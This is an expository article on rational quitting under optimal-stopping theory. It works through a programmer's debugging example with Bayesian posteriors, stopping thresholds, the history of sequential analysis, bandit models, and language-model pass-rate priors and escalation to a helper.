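# Rational quitting: deciding when to give up on a task that may be unsolvable

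## What does it mean to quit because a task may be unsolvable?

Rational quitting is the problem of when an agent, such as a person or a program, should give up on a task that it has so far failed to complete and that may be impossible. It belongs to the theory of optimal stopping, a branch of probability theory that grew out of wartime statistics in the 1940s. Ferguson, in *Optimal Stopping and Applications*, describes the general problem as choosing when to take some action, based on observations that arrive one after another, to maximize expected payoff or minimize expected cost. Here the action is giving up and the observations are failures. Each failure uses time or other resources, but also provides evidence about whether the task can be done.

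Suppose a programmer is trying to fix a function that fails one automated test, a small program that runs the function on a fixed input and checks the output. She tries ten changes, and the test fails after each one. The first failure hardly bothers her, since first fixes often don't work. After the tenth, she starts to wonder whether the test is wrong, or whether the fault is in a library she isn't allowed to edit. What has she learned from the tenth failure that she could not have learned from the first?

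A run of failures may mean that a task is unsolvable or that the person attempting it has been unlucky. *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* (Auster, Che and Mierendorff, 2022) gives the example of a theorist who searches for a proof for a long time without success. One failure does little to show which explanation is right, but ten in a row would take a lot of bad luck. For example, if each fix a programmer tries has a one-in-five chance of working on a repairable bug, ten straight failures will happen on about 11% of repairable bugs and on every bug she can't repair.

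### Three meanings of "it can't be done"

When a programmer says "it can't be done", she may mean that nobody could do it, for example because a test requires a function to return both 3 and 4 for the same input. She may mean that she can't do it with what she has, for example because the bug is in a component whose source code she can't open, though a colleague with access could fix it in a minute. Or she may mean that it isn't worth the effort, for example because the only sure fix is to spend three weeks rewriting the module for a feature that four people use.

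From here on, a task is *solvable* if this agent has a nonzero chance of completing it with the means it has, and *unsolvable* otherwise. The contradictory test and the locked component are therefore unsolvable, while the three-week rewrite is solvable but a bad idea.

The decision to quit depends only on whether another attempt is worth the time it takes. Suppose the programmer is certain that the bug is repairable, but each attempt takes an hour and has a 1% chance of working, and a repair would save 20 hours of work. An attempt then saves 0.2 hours on average and takes one, so she should quit even though she knows the task is solvable. Now suppose she thinks there is only a 10% chance that the bug is repairable, each attempt would fix a repairable bug one time in five, and a repair would save 500 hours. The next one-hour attempt would save 0.1 × 0.2 × 500 = 10 hours on average, so she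 should try again even though the task is probably unsolvable.

*A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* (Ross, 1968) proves a general version of this second case. A searcher looks for a hidden object and may stop at any time, for instance because the reward is too small to justify searching. Ross showed that an optimal strategy never stops when the next search's chance of success, multiplied by the reward, exceeds the cost of that search.

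Proof that a task is impossible would be enough reason to quit, since an attempt with no chance of success is worth nothing. But failures alone lower the probability that the task is solvable without ever bringing it to zero, so an agent who waits for certainty before quitting will never quit.

Once she has stopped, what she should do next depends on whether the task is impossible for anyone or only for her. She should tell whoever wrote the test if it contradicts itself, or find the colleague with access if that is all she lacks.

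### One failure, in numbers

The agent needs two probabilities to judge how strongly a failed attempt suggests that the task is unsolvable. The *prior*, p, is the probability the agent assigns, before the first attempt, to the task being solvable. The *success rate per attempt*, q, is the probability that one attempt succeeds if the task is solvable. To decide whether to quit, the agent also needs the *value*, V, of completing the task and the *cost per attempt*, c, which covers everything one more try uses up, including the value of the best other use of the time.

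Say the programmer starts with p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, and imagine a hundred bugs just like hers. Sixty are repairable and forty are not. She makes one attempt at each. The attempts fix 12 of the sixty (one in five) and none of the forty, which leaves 88 failures. Of those 88 bugs, 48 are repairable. So after one failure the probability that her own bug is repairable is 48/88, or about 0.55. This revised figure is the *posterior*, and the rule that produces it is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

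posterior = p(1 − q) / (1 − pq) = 0.48 / 0.88 ≈ 0.55

Odds make the pattern easier to see. She began with odds of 3 to 2 that the bug was repairable, or 1.5. One failure multiplies the odds by 1 − q, which is 0.8, and brings them to 1.2. The second failure multiplies them by 0.8 again, and so does the tenth, by which time the posterior has fallen to about 0.14. So the tenth failure, taken alone, is exactly as strong a piece of evidence as the first was. It matters more to her decision only because nine others came before it. (All this assumes that the attempts are alike. If she is crossing suspects off a short list, each failure also changes the odds for the next attempt.)

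The higher q is, the more one failure should lower her estimate that the bug is repairable. If she normally fixes repairable bugs of this sort nine times out of ten, a single failure lowers that estimate from 0.6 to 0.13. If each attempt has only a one-in-a-hundred chance of fixing a repairable bug, the estimate falls to just under 0.598. Both q and the starting probability p are the agent's own estimates, so an agent who calculates correctly can still quit at the wrong time if those estimates are bad.

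A *stopping rule* specifies, for every history of attempts that the agent might see, whether to continue or quit. Ferguson's formal definition allows the rule to use a coin toss, but not to depend on observations that the agent has not yet made. "Quit after nine failures" is a stopping rule. So is "quit once the posterior drops below 0.2", which is the same rule given the programmer's numbers. "Quit unless the next attempt is going to work" is not a stopping rule, because it depends on the result of an attempt that the agent has not yet made.

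### Two ways to be wrong

Since nobody can follow that last policy, any rule will sometimes err. It may end a run that would have succeeded, which is a *false stop*. Or it may carry on with a run that cannot succeed, which is *futile continuation*. Compare three programmers with the same prior and the same success rate who differ only in patience:

| Quits after | Chance of giving up on a repairable bug | Attempts wasted on an unrepairable bug |
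|---|---|---|
| 3 failures | 51% | 3 |
| 10 failures | 11% | 10 |
| 20 failures | 1% | 20 |

Waiting longer before quitting means abandoning fewer solvable tasks but making more futile attempts on unsolvable ones. If a rule only counts failures, moving the quitting point can only trade one error for the other, because up to that point an unlucky run on a repairable bug looks the same as a run on an unrepairable one. The trade-off usually holds, but better evidence can reduce both errors at once. That evidence might come from an error message that names the missing permission, or from ten minutes spent reading the library's documentation.

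The right balance between stopping too early and continuing in vain depends on how much is lost by each error. Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* sets out the classic version, in which someone must judge which of two hypotheses is true. Each of the two possible wrong choices carries its own loss, and so does each further observation. The best rule is to keep observing while the probability stays inside a middle band and to decide once it leaves, and the edges of the band depend on the three losses. For someone deciding whether to quit, a false stop forfeits V, minus whatever the remaining attempts would have used up, and each futile attempt wastes c. When c is small and V is large, a rational agent will accept many futile attempts and may look obstinate from outside. An error rate alone therefore can't show that someone is bad at deciding when to quit.

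Auster, Che and Mierendorff study a decision maker who can't settle on a single prior and instead holds a range of them, judging every option by the prior that makes it look worst. Late in a search, she worries most that the theorem is true and she is about to abandon it, so she keeps going well past the point where an agent with one prior would stop. Early on, she worries most that the search is in vain. If she also foresees that she will later refuse to stop, she may quit at random, much too soon, to prevent that. The same caution can therefore make her quit too late or too early.

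### What effort already spent does and doesn't count for

By lunchtime the programmer has spent four hours on the task. Not wanting to waste them is no reason to carry on, because she can't get them back whichever way she decides. Economists call this a sunk cost. In Ross's model, the searcher can treat the search as starting anew at any moment, with the current posterior as the prior, so sunk costs don't enter the calculation.

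The failures during those hours do count, because the posterior already reflects them, and they are easy to confuse with the hours themselves. Two programmers who have each seen ten equally informative attempts fail have the same posterior, even if one's test takes an hour to run and the other's takes a second. If the next attempt would take them the same time and effort, they should make the same decision. But if two programmers have each spent ten hours, one on ten failed attempts and the other on installing software before her first try, only the first has reason to be more pessimistic than when she started.

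Past effort can also affect the rest of the task. A half-finished repair may be cheaper to complete, and an exhausted budget may make each further hour more expensive. These are good reasons to continue or to quit, but only because they affect the current values of c, q and V. They would be equally good reasons if someone else had spent the effort and money.

### Where the idea comes from

The theory began with weapons testing during the Second World War. The US Navy compared projectile designs by firing them in pairs, and the standard statistical advice was to fix the number of rounds in advance, say 1,000, and judge at the end. According to Milton Friedman's memoir, which Coleman quotes, Captain Garret Schuyler objected that this was wasteful because a seasoned ordnance officer could often see after a few hundred rounds that one design was plainly better or worse. Friedman and W. Allen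 Wallis, then at the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, realized that a test designed to allow early stopping might be better than one of fixed length.

Wallis and Friedman then had to decide whether to quit working on the idea themselves. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) reproduces Wallis's recollection of the decision. Friedman was fairly confident that they could work the idea out, while Wallis suspected that the mathematics was too hard for them. They gave the problem to Abraham Wald, a stronger mathematical statistician, knowing that they might get little credit. This is a clear example of quitting because a task may be impossible for the agent, though not necessarily for everyone. Wald was also doubtful at first. He telephoned the next day to say that the idea was logical but that he expected nothing to come of it. The day after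 that, he called to say that such tests existed and were more powerful than current ones, and that he could explain how to make them.

MacTutor, a history of mathematics archive, dates Wald's general solution to 1943, and he published it in 1945 as *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. After every observation, his test either accepts the hypothesis, rejects it or calls for another observation. The encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis* cites Dodge and Romig's 1929 inspection schemes as forerunners, which drew a second sample from a batch of goods only if the first was inconclusive. Although Wald's method originated in military work, Medlin, Dennis and colleagues found in a review for the US Department of Defense that recent military testing had underused it.

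Wald's tests are for choosing between hypotheses. The idea of giving up on a search came from operations research, the mathematical study of how to allocate effort. Black (1965), in *Discrete Sequential Search*, considered a target hidden in one of several regions, where each look has a cost and may miss the target even in the right region. His rule is to look next where the probability of finding the target, given the looks that have already failed, is highest per unit of cost. However, Black's searcher never gives up before finding the target, and decides only where to look next.

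Ross allowed the searcher to stop before finding the object. He credits an earlier model by Milton Chew, in which the searcher pays a penalty for stopping without the object, and the object may be in a box where every search would overlook it. Chew (1973), in *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem*, calls such a place an "unsearchable" location and gives it its own prior probability. If the object is there, the task is unsolvable, because searching the other boxes can't find it. The best order of search was already known by then, but the best time to stop wasn't, and Chew could characterise it only under a restriction on the size of the penalty.

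A third line of work concerns what the agent would do instead. In a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, the agent divides its efforts among several options and learns their success rates by trying them. Allied scientists worked on the problem during the Second World War, and Peter Whittle later recalled a suggestion that they drop it over Germany as "the ultimate instrument of intellectual sabotage". ORSNZ (2021), the operations research society of New Zealand, repeats the story in its account of his work, and Sklar, Shih and Lavori trace it to his published comments on a 1979 paper by John Gittins. *Gittins Index, Pandora's Box, and Miller's Model of Learning and Labor* (2021) recounts that Gittins and Jones in 1974, and Gittins again in 1979, showed that each option can be assigned a single number that depends only on that option's own state, and that always working on the option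 with the highest number is optimal.

The simplest bandit problem is a quitting problem. Ferguson describes the version that Bradt, Johnson and Karlin published in 1956, in which doctors choose between a treatment whose cure rate they know and a new one whose rate they don't. If it is ever right to switch to the known treatment, it is right to stay with it for every later patient, so the only decision is when to give up on the new one.

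Psychologists adopted bandit problems to study how people choose under uncertainty. Sukhov, Dubey and colleagues point out in *When to Keep Trying and When to Let Go* that the standard version doesn't capture quitting very well, because a player can always return to an option she has left. They therefore combined it with the secretary problem, in which candidates appear one at a time and a rejected candidate is gone for good. In their game, a player who abandons an option loses it permanently, as people who leave jobs or relationships often do. The options range from poor to excellent, so players mostly risk staying with a mediocre one. A programmer facing a contradictory test has a harder case, because she gets no small rewards along the way to show how she is doing.

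## How many failures should it take to quit when every attempt is alike?

In the simplest model of quitting, each attempt at a solvable task has the same chance of success, q, however many attempts have failed. The agent knows q, the value V of success and the cost c of each attempt. It starts with a prior probability p that the task is solvable, and it gets nothing for quitting.

Each failure multiplies the odds of solvability by 1 − q, so after k failures in a row

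odds = p/(1 − p) × (1 − q)^k

and the posterior is odds/(1 + odds). The next attempt succeeds with probability posterior × q, so it is worth making as long as

posterior × q × V > c

The programmer started with p = 0.6 and q = 0.2. Suppose a repair is worth 100 to her and each attempt costs 5. Then q × V is 20, and she should continue while her posterior is above 5/20, or 0.25. After six failures it is 0.28, and the seventh attempt is worth 5.6, slightly more than it costs. After the seventh failure the posterior is 0.24 and the next attempt is worth 4.8, so she should quit.

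With this rule she repairs the bug 47% of the time, makes 5.2 attempts on average and comes out 21.6 ahead after costs. She also gives up on 21% of repairable bugs. Quitting one failure earlier or later makes little difference, since quitting after six would leave her 21.2 ahead and quitting after eight 21.5. Quitting after three would leave her 16.0 ahead, and quitting after twenty only 4.5.

### Why it is enough to look one attempt ahead

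The rule compares quitting now with trying once more and then quitting. This seems short-sighted, because an attempt that isn't worth making on its own might be worth making as the first of several.

In this model, if the next attempt isn't worth making on its own, the chance to make later attempts can't make it worthwhile. Any plan for going on sets a maximum number of further attempts and stops at the first success. Its expected payoff is a sum with one term for each attempt: the probability that she gets as far as making that attempt, times (posterior × q × V − c), with the posterior she would hold by then. Every failure lowers the posterior, so the part in brackets shrinks from one attempt to the next. Once it is zero or negative for the next attempt, it is negative for all later ones, and no plan for going on can have a positive total. While it is still positive, trying once more and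 then quitting beats quitting now. So she should quit as soon as it is no longer positive for the next attempt.

*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter of Ferguson's text, proves a general version. A stopping problem is *monotone* if, once the one-step comparison favours stopping, it favours stopping at every later stage, whatever the agent observes. When there is a last stage, Ferguson works backwards from it to show that looking one step ahead is optimal in every monotone problem. When there is no last stage, he needs extra conditions. In one of his counterexamples, the agent receives 1/(n + 1) for stopping after n steps and 2 for never stopping, so a one-step comparison leads it to stop at once and collect 1. Looking one step ahead is still optimal if never stopping brings no such bonus and the payoff is a bounded reward minus costs that only accumulate. The programmer's problem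 meets both conditions.

Looking only one step ahead can err only by stopping too soon. If one more step is worth taking by itself, continuing is right in any problem. The rule can stop too soon when a step that loses by itself makes a later step worthwhile, for instance when a first attempt is preparation for a second. This can't happen when all attempts are identical.

The programmer can also work out her quitting point before she begins, because the only thing that can happen before she quits, apart from success, is another failure. It is the first whole number k that is at least

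ln[ p/(1 − p) × (qV − c)/c ] / ln[ 1/(1 − q) ]

which in her case is 1.504/0.223 = 6.7, rounded up to 7. Ferguson finds the same kind of answer for a proofreader who pays for each reading and for each misprint left in the text. If the number of misprints follows a Poisson distribution and every reading catches each remaining misprint with the same probability, the expected catch falls by a constant factor each time. The proofreader should then fix the number of readings in advance and ignore how many misprints actually turn up.

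### How the answer moves with p, q and c

The table changes one of the programmer's numbers at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Quits after | Posterior when she quits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 failures | 0.24 |
| p = 0.3 | 2 failures | 0.22 |
| p = 0.9 | 15 failures | 0.24 |
| c = 10 | 2 failures | 0.49 |
| V = 1,000 | 19 failures | 0.02 |
| q = 0.05 | never starts | 0.60 |
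| q = 0.1 | 4 failures | 0.50 |
| q = 0.5 | 4 failures | 0.09 |
| q = 0.9 | 2 failures | 0.01 |

If she starts out more confident that the task is solvable, she makes more attempts but stops at nearly the same posterior, because the stopping threshold depends only on c, q and V. For a given q, only the ratio of c to V matters, so a prize ten times as large has the same effect as attempts that cost a tenth as much. Either change raises the number of failures before she quits from 7 to 19. The increase is less than tenfold because each failure cuts the odds that the task is solvable by a constant factor, so the number of failures grows roughly with the logarithm of V/c. That number has no upper limit, and if attempts cost nothing, she never quits.

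A higher success rate, q, makes each attempt worth more, but it also makes each failure stronger evidence that the bug can't be repaired. She therefore persists longest at middling rates, quitting only after seven failures when q is between about 0.13 and 0.26.

### When the success rate is unknown too

So far the programmer has known that each attempt at a repairable bug has a chance q = 1/5 of fixing it. More realistically, some repairable bugs are easy for her, others are very hard, and she doesn't know which kind this is. Suppose that, if the bug is repairable, q follows a Beta(1,4) distribution. Beta distributions describe quantities between 0 and 1, and this one has an average of 1/5, the same as her old q, but puts more weight on low rates than on high ones.

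Each failure now makes the bug less likely to be repairable, and more likely to be hard if it is repairable. The chance of k straight failures on a repairable bug is the average of (1 − q)^k over the distribution of q, or 4/(4 + k). Her odds that the bug is repairable after k failures are therefore 1.5 × 4/(4 + k). If it is repairable, the next attempt succeeds with probability 1/(5 + k). These odds and the probability of success both fall with every failure, so the problem is still monotone and the one-step rule is still optimal.

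| Failures so far | Posterior (q known) | Next attempt is worth | Posterior (q unknown) | Chance of success if repairable | Next attempt is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 12.0 | 0.60 | 1/5 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 10.9 | 0.55 | 1/6 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 9.8 | 0.50 | 1/7 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 8.7 | 0.46 | 1/8 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 7.6 | 0.43 | 1/9 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 6.6 | 0.40 | 1/10 | 4.0 |
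| 6 | 0.28 | 5.6 | 0.38 | 1/11 | 3.4 |
| 7 | 0.24 | 4.8 | 0.35 | 1/12 | 2.9 |

She now quits after four failures, when the posterior probability that she can repair the bug is 0.43. It would take fifteen failures to lower that probability to 0.24, the point at which she quit before. She stops this early mainly because, even if she could repair the bug, it would probably take her too long. Quitting after four failures is still the right choice, even though it means giving up on half of the bugs she could have repaired.

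Quitting is a decision that another attempt isn't worth its cost, and it doesn't require concluding that the task is impossible. If she tells her manager "it can't be fixed" rather than "I've stopped", she is making a claim that she calculates is 57% likely to be true. The table of changed inputs shows that, depending on the cost of an attempt, a rational agent may quit when the probability that the task is solvable is still 0.49 or continue until it falls to 0.02.

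Not knowing q can make an agent quit later rather than sooner. With V at 1,000, the programmer who knows her success rate quits after 19 failures, and the one who doesn't know hers quits after 28. If the bug were repairable, a long run of failures would be very unlikely at a known rate of one in five. The programmer who doesn't know her rate can explain the run by supposing that the bug is repairable but very hard, so she goes on if the prize is large enough.

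### Measuring effort in hours

Many tasks don't divide into attempts. A mathematician looking for a proof just keeps working, and the idea either comes or doesn't. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, study this case, and an earlier version, Cripps, Keller and Rady (2003), sets out the derivation. If the task is solvable, success arrives at a constant rate λ per hour of work. In a short time dt without success, the posterior π changes by

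dπ = −λπ(1 − π) dt

which means that the odds shrink by a factor of e^(−λt) over t hours. If work costs c an hour and a success is worth V, the agent should go on while πλV > c. With λ = 0.2 an hour and the programmer's other numbers, that is about seven and a half hours. Ross, in *Infinitesimal Look-Ahead Stopping Rules*, gives sufficient conditions for this kind of rule, which looks only an instant ahead, to be optimal.

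In the bandit that Cripps and colleagues analyse, the agent can keep collecting rewards after the first success. The agent chooses between a safe option that pays s a year and a risky one that may be worthless. If the risky option is good, it pays lump sums at random times, averaging g a year, and the first of them proves that it is good. Suppose a researcher can choose between a safe job that pays 1 a year and a research programme that, if good, brings a breakthrough worth 20 every five years on average, so that g is 4. If she compares only this year's expected pay, she gives up when her posterior probability that the programme is good falls to s/g, or 0.25. If she also counts future pay, discounted at 5% a year, she continues until it falls to 0.0625. Starting from p = 0.6, she gives up after seven and a half years without a breakthrough under the first rule and after more than fifteen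 under the second.

The short-sighted comparison seems to fail here only because success has been undervalued. A breakthrough brings 20 at once and lets her keep a programme that beats her safe job by 3 a year, which is worth another 60 at a 5% discount rate. With V = 80 and c = 1, the old condition, πλV > c, gives the cut-off of 0.0625 exactly. Someone who counts only the first payoff from a success will quit too early.

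She may still abandon a good programme. If the programme is good, the chance that she abandons it is the odds she gives it when she quits divided by the odds she gave it at the start. That is about 4% here, compared with 22% under the short-sighted cut-off. Cripps and colleagues point out that such mistakes become rarer as the agent becomes more patient or the possible reward grows.

They mainly studied several people working on the same uncertain idea and seeing one another's results. A group that shares its gains should persist to a lower posterior than one person working alone, because a breakthrough by any member benefits everyone. With the researcher's numbers, two cooperating people should put in about 18.5 years of work between them before quitting, against 15.6 for one person. But each would rather the other did the work. In the symmetric equilibrium, they do no more in total than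 one person would have done alone, and they work ever more slowly as they approach the quitting point. So when a field drops a problem, that is weaker evidence that the problem is hopeless than it would be if the field's members had shared their gains.

### Where a language model's prior could come from

A language model has no obvious starting value of p, but anyone who has run it many times on many problems can estimate one. Its *pass rate* on a problem is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and several research groups have fitted Beta distributions to how pass rates vary across problems.

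*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that if pass rates have a Beta(a,b) distribution, the average chance that a problem is still unsolved after k attempts eventually shrinks in proportion to k^(−a). The programmer's 4/(4 + k) is the case a = 1, b = 4. This decline is much slower than the (1 − q)^k of a single known rate, because the easy problems are solved early and the hard ones remain. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) fits the same kind of curve to coding and mathematics results and multiplies it by a ceiling, the share of problems the model would solve with unlimited attempts. This ceiling corresponds roughly to p.

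Without a ceiling, a Beta distribution rules out unsolvable problems, since every pass rate is above zero. An agent with such a prior can still have reason to quit. If its pass rates follow Beta(0.12, 0.88), its first attempt has a 12% chance of success, the same as the programmer's. After k failures, its chance is 0.12/(1 + k), so with V = 100 and c = 5 it should quit after two failures, even though it is still certain that the task is solvable. Repeated runs can't easily show which kind of prior is right, since a model would fail 24 times in a row on 79% of problems where its pass rate is 1%. Whether a problem is unsolvable or has a pass rate of one in a million also matters little for deciding when to quit.

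*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier researchers found the standard Beta distribution too inflexible to fit real pass rates and switched to a version with three parameters. The paper shows how to fit that version directly to counts of successes. A distribution fitted to one set of problems is also a poor prior for a different kind of task. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) reduces this problem by predicting a success rate for the particular question and centring the Beta distribution on a recalibrated version of that prediction, so a question that looks hard starts with a lower prior.

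Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, fitted a separate Beta distribution for each of four models, from 24 attempts at each of 57 olympiad-level mathematics problems. They also tested the assumption that attempts are alike. If each block of computing gives a run the same independent chance q of success, the run's chance of succeeding within K blocks is 1 − (1 − q)^K. They estimated q from short runs and used the formula to predict how many of 171 long runs would succeed by each stage. The typical error was 2.4 runs for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 4.0 for GPT-5.4, but 7.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 8.3 for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. Opus's blocks were not alike, because it often found the right strategy in one block and needed later blocks to complete the proof.

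### Asking someone instead

Agents with a colleague or a supervisor can ask for help instead of trying again or giving up. Suppose the programmer can hand the bug to a colleague who is sure to fix it, but she counts the favours and delay as a loss of 70. Handing it over then leaves her 30 ahead, so fixing it herself would gain her only 70 more. She should keep trying while posterior × q × 70 exceeds 5, which means asking for help after five failures. If the loss were only 40, she should ask at once.

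Two models published in 2026 address this question for AI agents. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026), an agent lacks a detail it needs, such as the longest delivery time a purchasing manager will accept. Each search of past records finds the detail with a fixed probability if it is there and always fails if it isn't, so the agent's belief that it is there follows the formula for repeated attempts. The agent can instead ask the manager, who is only sometimes available but always gives the right answer. The agent can't abandon the task, and a successful search is worth the waiting and the manager's time that it saves.

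Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with nothing else to do needs only two numbers: how many searches must fail before it asks, and how many must fail before it stops searching while it waits for the reply. In their example, the detail is in the records with probability 0.6, and if it is there, each search finds it half the time. When interrupting the manager is barely disruptive, the agent should ask at once, keep searching until five searches have failed, and withdraw the question if it finds the detail. When an interruption is very disruptive, the agent should ask only after six searches have failed.

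In the model, an agent with other work to do may do better to ask its manager sooner. It can do that work while the manager considers the question, whereas every search takes time away from it. So an agent that rarely asks is not necessarily using its manager's time well.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) considers a small language model that writes an answer step by step and can hand the question to a stronger, more expensive model at any point. After each step, a signal such as the small model's uncertainty about its next word raises or lowers the estimated probability that it will answer correctly. A simple policy chooses the cheaper of handing over now and finishing alone, but it leaves out the option of continuing for a while and handing over later.

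In Shaikh's simulation, the small model is right 60% of the time and the stronger one 90%. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.15 for a handover and 0.002 for each of the 40 steps. The average penalty is therefore 0.25 for handing over immediately, counting the stronger model's mistakes, and 0.48 for finishing alone, so the simple policy favours handing over. If the first step revealed for certain whether the small model would succeed, the small model could finish the 60% of questions it was going to get right and hand over the rest, for an average penalty of about 0.15. Real signals are weaker, but they accumulate, so the optimal policy waited for more evidence. It handed over only 40% of questions and got 96.0% right, at a lower computing cost than the simple policy, which handed over 68% and got 93.4% right.

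Waiting can help even though a Bayesian agent can't expect to become more optimistic. On average, its probability after the next observation equals its probability now. The programmer's first attempt takes her from 0.6 to 1 with probability 0.12 and to 0.55 with probability 0.88, which average out at 0.6. As Shaikh explains, waiting is valuable because the agent will act differently depending on what it learns, just as an option to buy a share has value even if nobody can predict the share's price. The programmer's rule needs no separate allowance for this, because only a success could change her mind about quitting, and her calculation already includes that. The small model, by contrast, may receive a discouraging signal followed by several good ones. If the penalty for waiting is large, the information may not justify it. When Shaikh made the penalty for each step ten times larger, the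 optimal policy was to hand over almost at once.

Shaikh also made some of the small model's wrong answers look just like right ones. When 30% of the wrong answers did, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the small model called the stronger one less often even though it needed the help more. These figures come from simulated signals, not a real model, and assume that the stronger model does equally well on every question. In practice, a question the small model gets wrong may well be hard for the stronger one too, so each sign that the small model is failing would also lower the value of calling the stronger one.

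### When no single prior seems right

All of these rules need a starting probability, or prior. Suppose the programmer can't settle on one between 0.4 and 0.8, and judges each plan by the prior in that range that makes it look worst. Does she quit earlier or later than someone with a single prior?

If quitting pays the same whether or not the bug is repairable, she quits earlier. The worst case is always that the bug is unrepairable and her effort is wasted, so she acts as if her prior were 0.4 and stops after four failures. Auster, Che and Mierendorff note in *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* that ambiguity adds nothing new in cases like this. The agent in their model persists because she must eventually choose an answer, and a wrong one leaves her worse off.

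Suppose the programmer has to report the bug as unrepairable when she quits, and loses 50 if it was repairable after all. At the outset her main worry is still wasted effort, and she plans to quit after six failures, based on the 0.4 prior. After the sixth failure, her posteriors range from 0.15 to 0.51. The worst case for quitting is now at the top of that range, where her expected loss from a false report is about 26. If she makes one more attempt and then quits, her expected loss in the worst case is about 15. So she tries again, although a programmer with a single prior of 0.4 would have stopped. By the fourteenth failure, quitting is better even under the 0.8 prior, so she stops then at the latest.

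More failures don't settle her doubt about the prior. Each one multiplies the odds at both ends of her range by 0.8, so the highest odds stay six times the lowest however many times she fails. *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* also finds that a wider range strengthens both the late refusal to stop and the random early quitting. If the range is wide enough, she will on average search longer when what she is looking for is less likely to exist, whereas an agent with one accurate prior would search for less time.

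## What if one failure changes the chance of the next attempt?

When every attempt is alike, each failure makes the next attempt a little less promising, and the agent can quit the first time an attempt isn't worth the effort. In many tasks, though, a failure changes the next attempt. A programmer who has ruled out one file as the source of a fault has fewer places left to look, so her next attempt may be more likely to succeed even though the task as a whole looks more hopeless. A failed repair can also leave her code in a worse state, which may make the next attempt less likely to succeed while the task remains as solvable as ever.

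### Crossing places off a list

*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes a search for a letter. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in a desk with eight drawers, each equally likely to hold it, and a 20% chance that it is somewhere else. Someone opens the drawers one by one and finds nothing. After each empty drawer, how likely is it that the letter is in the desk, and how likely is it that the letter is in the next drawer?

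We can treat the letter as equally likely to be in any of ten places, the eight drawers and two places outside the desk. After we find i drawers empty, 10 − i places are left, and 8 − i of them are drawers. The chance that the letter is in the desk is therefore (8 − i)/(10 − i), and the chance that it is in the next drawer is 1/(10 − i).

The same answer follows from Bayes' rule for any number of drawers, n, and any prior, p. If the letter is in the desk, the first i drawers are all empty with probability (n − i)/n, and if it is elsewhere, they are certain to be empty. So

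chance that it is in the desk = p(n − i) / (n − ip)

chance that it is in the next drawer = p / (n − ip)

| Empty drawers so far | Chance that the letter is in the desk | Chance that it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Falk and colleagues call these the long-term and short-term hope functions. Each empty drawer rules out one place where the letter could have been, which raises the probability of every remaining place, including the next drawer. The probability that the letter is in the desk still falls, because the desk has one fewer possible drawer while the two places outside it remain.

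Suppose the letter is worth 100 and opening a drawer costs 8. The first drawer is worth 0.10 × 100 = 10, so the searcher should open it. Each later drawer is worth more and costs the same, so she should keep going until she finds the letter or runs out of drawers. After seven empty drawers the letter is probably not in the desk, but she should still open the eighth, which is worth 33. If that is empty too, she knows the letter isn't in the desk, whereas repeated failures at identical attempts could never prove a task unsolvable.

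If she looks only one step ahead, she can now stop too soon. If each drawer costs 12, the first is worth 10 and the second 11.1, so neither is worth opening for its own sake. But each empty drawer makes the remaining ones more valuable. A search of the whole desk finds the letter 80% of the time and opens 5.2 drawers on average, so it leaves her 80 − 62.4 = 17.6 ahead on average. Since the drawers only get better, opening a few and then giving up is never the best plan. She should search the whole desk if a drawer costs less than about 15.4, and otherwise not start. If she opens seven empty drawers at 12 each, the 84 she has spent is a sunk cost, and she should still open the eighth.

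The searcher has to remember which drawers she has opened. Falk and colleagues imagine an absent-minded professor who forgets at once and may open the same drawer again. If she picks a drawer at random each time, every attempt has q = 1/8, and both kinds of hope fall with each failure. After seven failures, her next drawer has a 0.08 chance of containing the letter, compared with 0.33 for a searcher who kept track. At a cost of 8 a drawer, the professor should quit at that point, while the other searcher should go on.

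The searcher may also overlook the letter. If she finds it only 90% of the time when she looks in the right drawer, her chance of finding it in the next drawer rises to 0.24 by the eighth drawer. It then drops to 0.03, because she would have to start searching the same drawers again. Checking every drawer once no longer proves that the letter isn't in the desk, but it is still the natural point to quit.

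People find these chances hard to judge. Falk and colleagues gave 36 undergraduates and 25 high-school seniors two problems each, one about long-term hope and one about short-term hope. One problem was about the desk, and the other, which had the same mathematical structure, was about a late-night bus that might have stopped running. Some versions asked for numbers, which nobody got right, and others asked only for the direction of change. Long-term hope fell in 35 subjects' answers and short-term hope rose in 27, but only 12 subjects gave both answers.

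Two-thirds of the answers held one of the probabilities fixed. Some subjects didn't change the probability that the letter was in the desk, however many drawers were found empty. One wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Others kept the probability for each unopened drawer at 10%. All the subjects had studied some statistics, and Falk and colleagues suspect that they had overlearned the rule that past coin tosses don't affect the next one.

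These two mistakes would affect quitting in opposite ways. Suppose the eighth drawer sticks and costs 20 to open. Opening it is worth 33, so the searcher should do it. Someone who keeps each drawer at 10% would value opening it at 10 and quit too soon. Someone who keeps the desk at 80% would value opening it at 80, and would still open it if it cost 50. But the subjects only estimated chances and never had to decide whether to continue.

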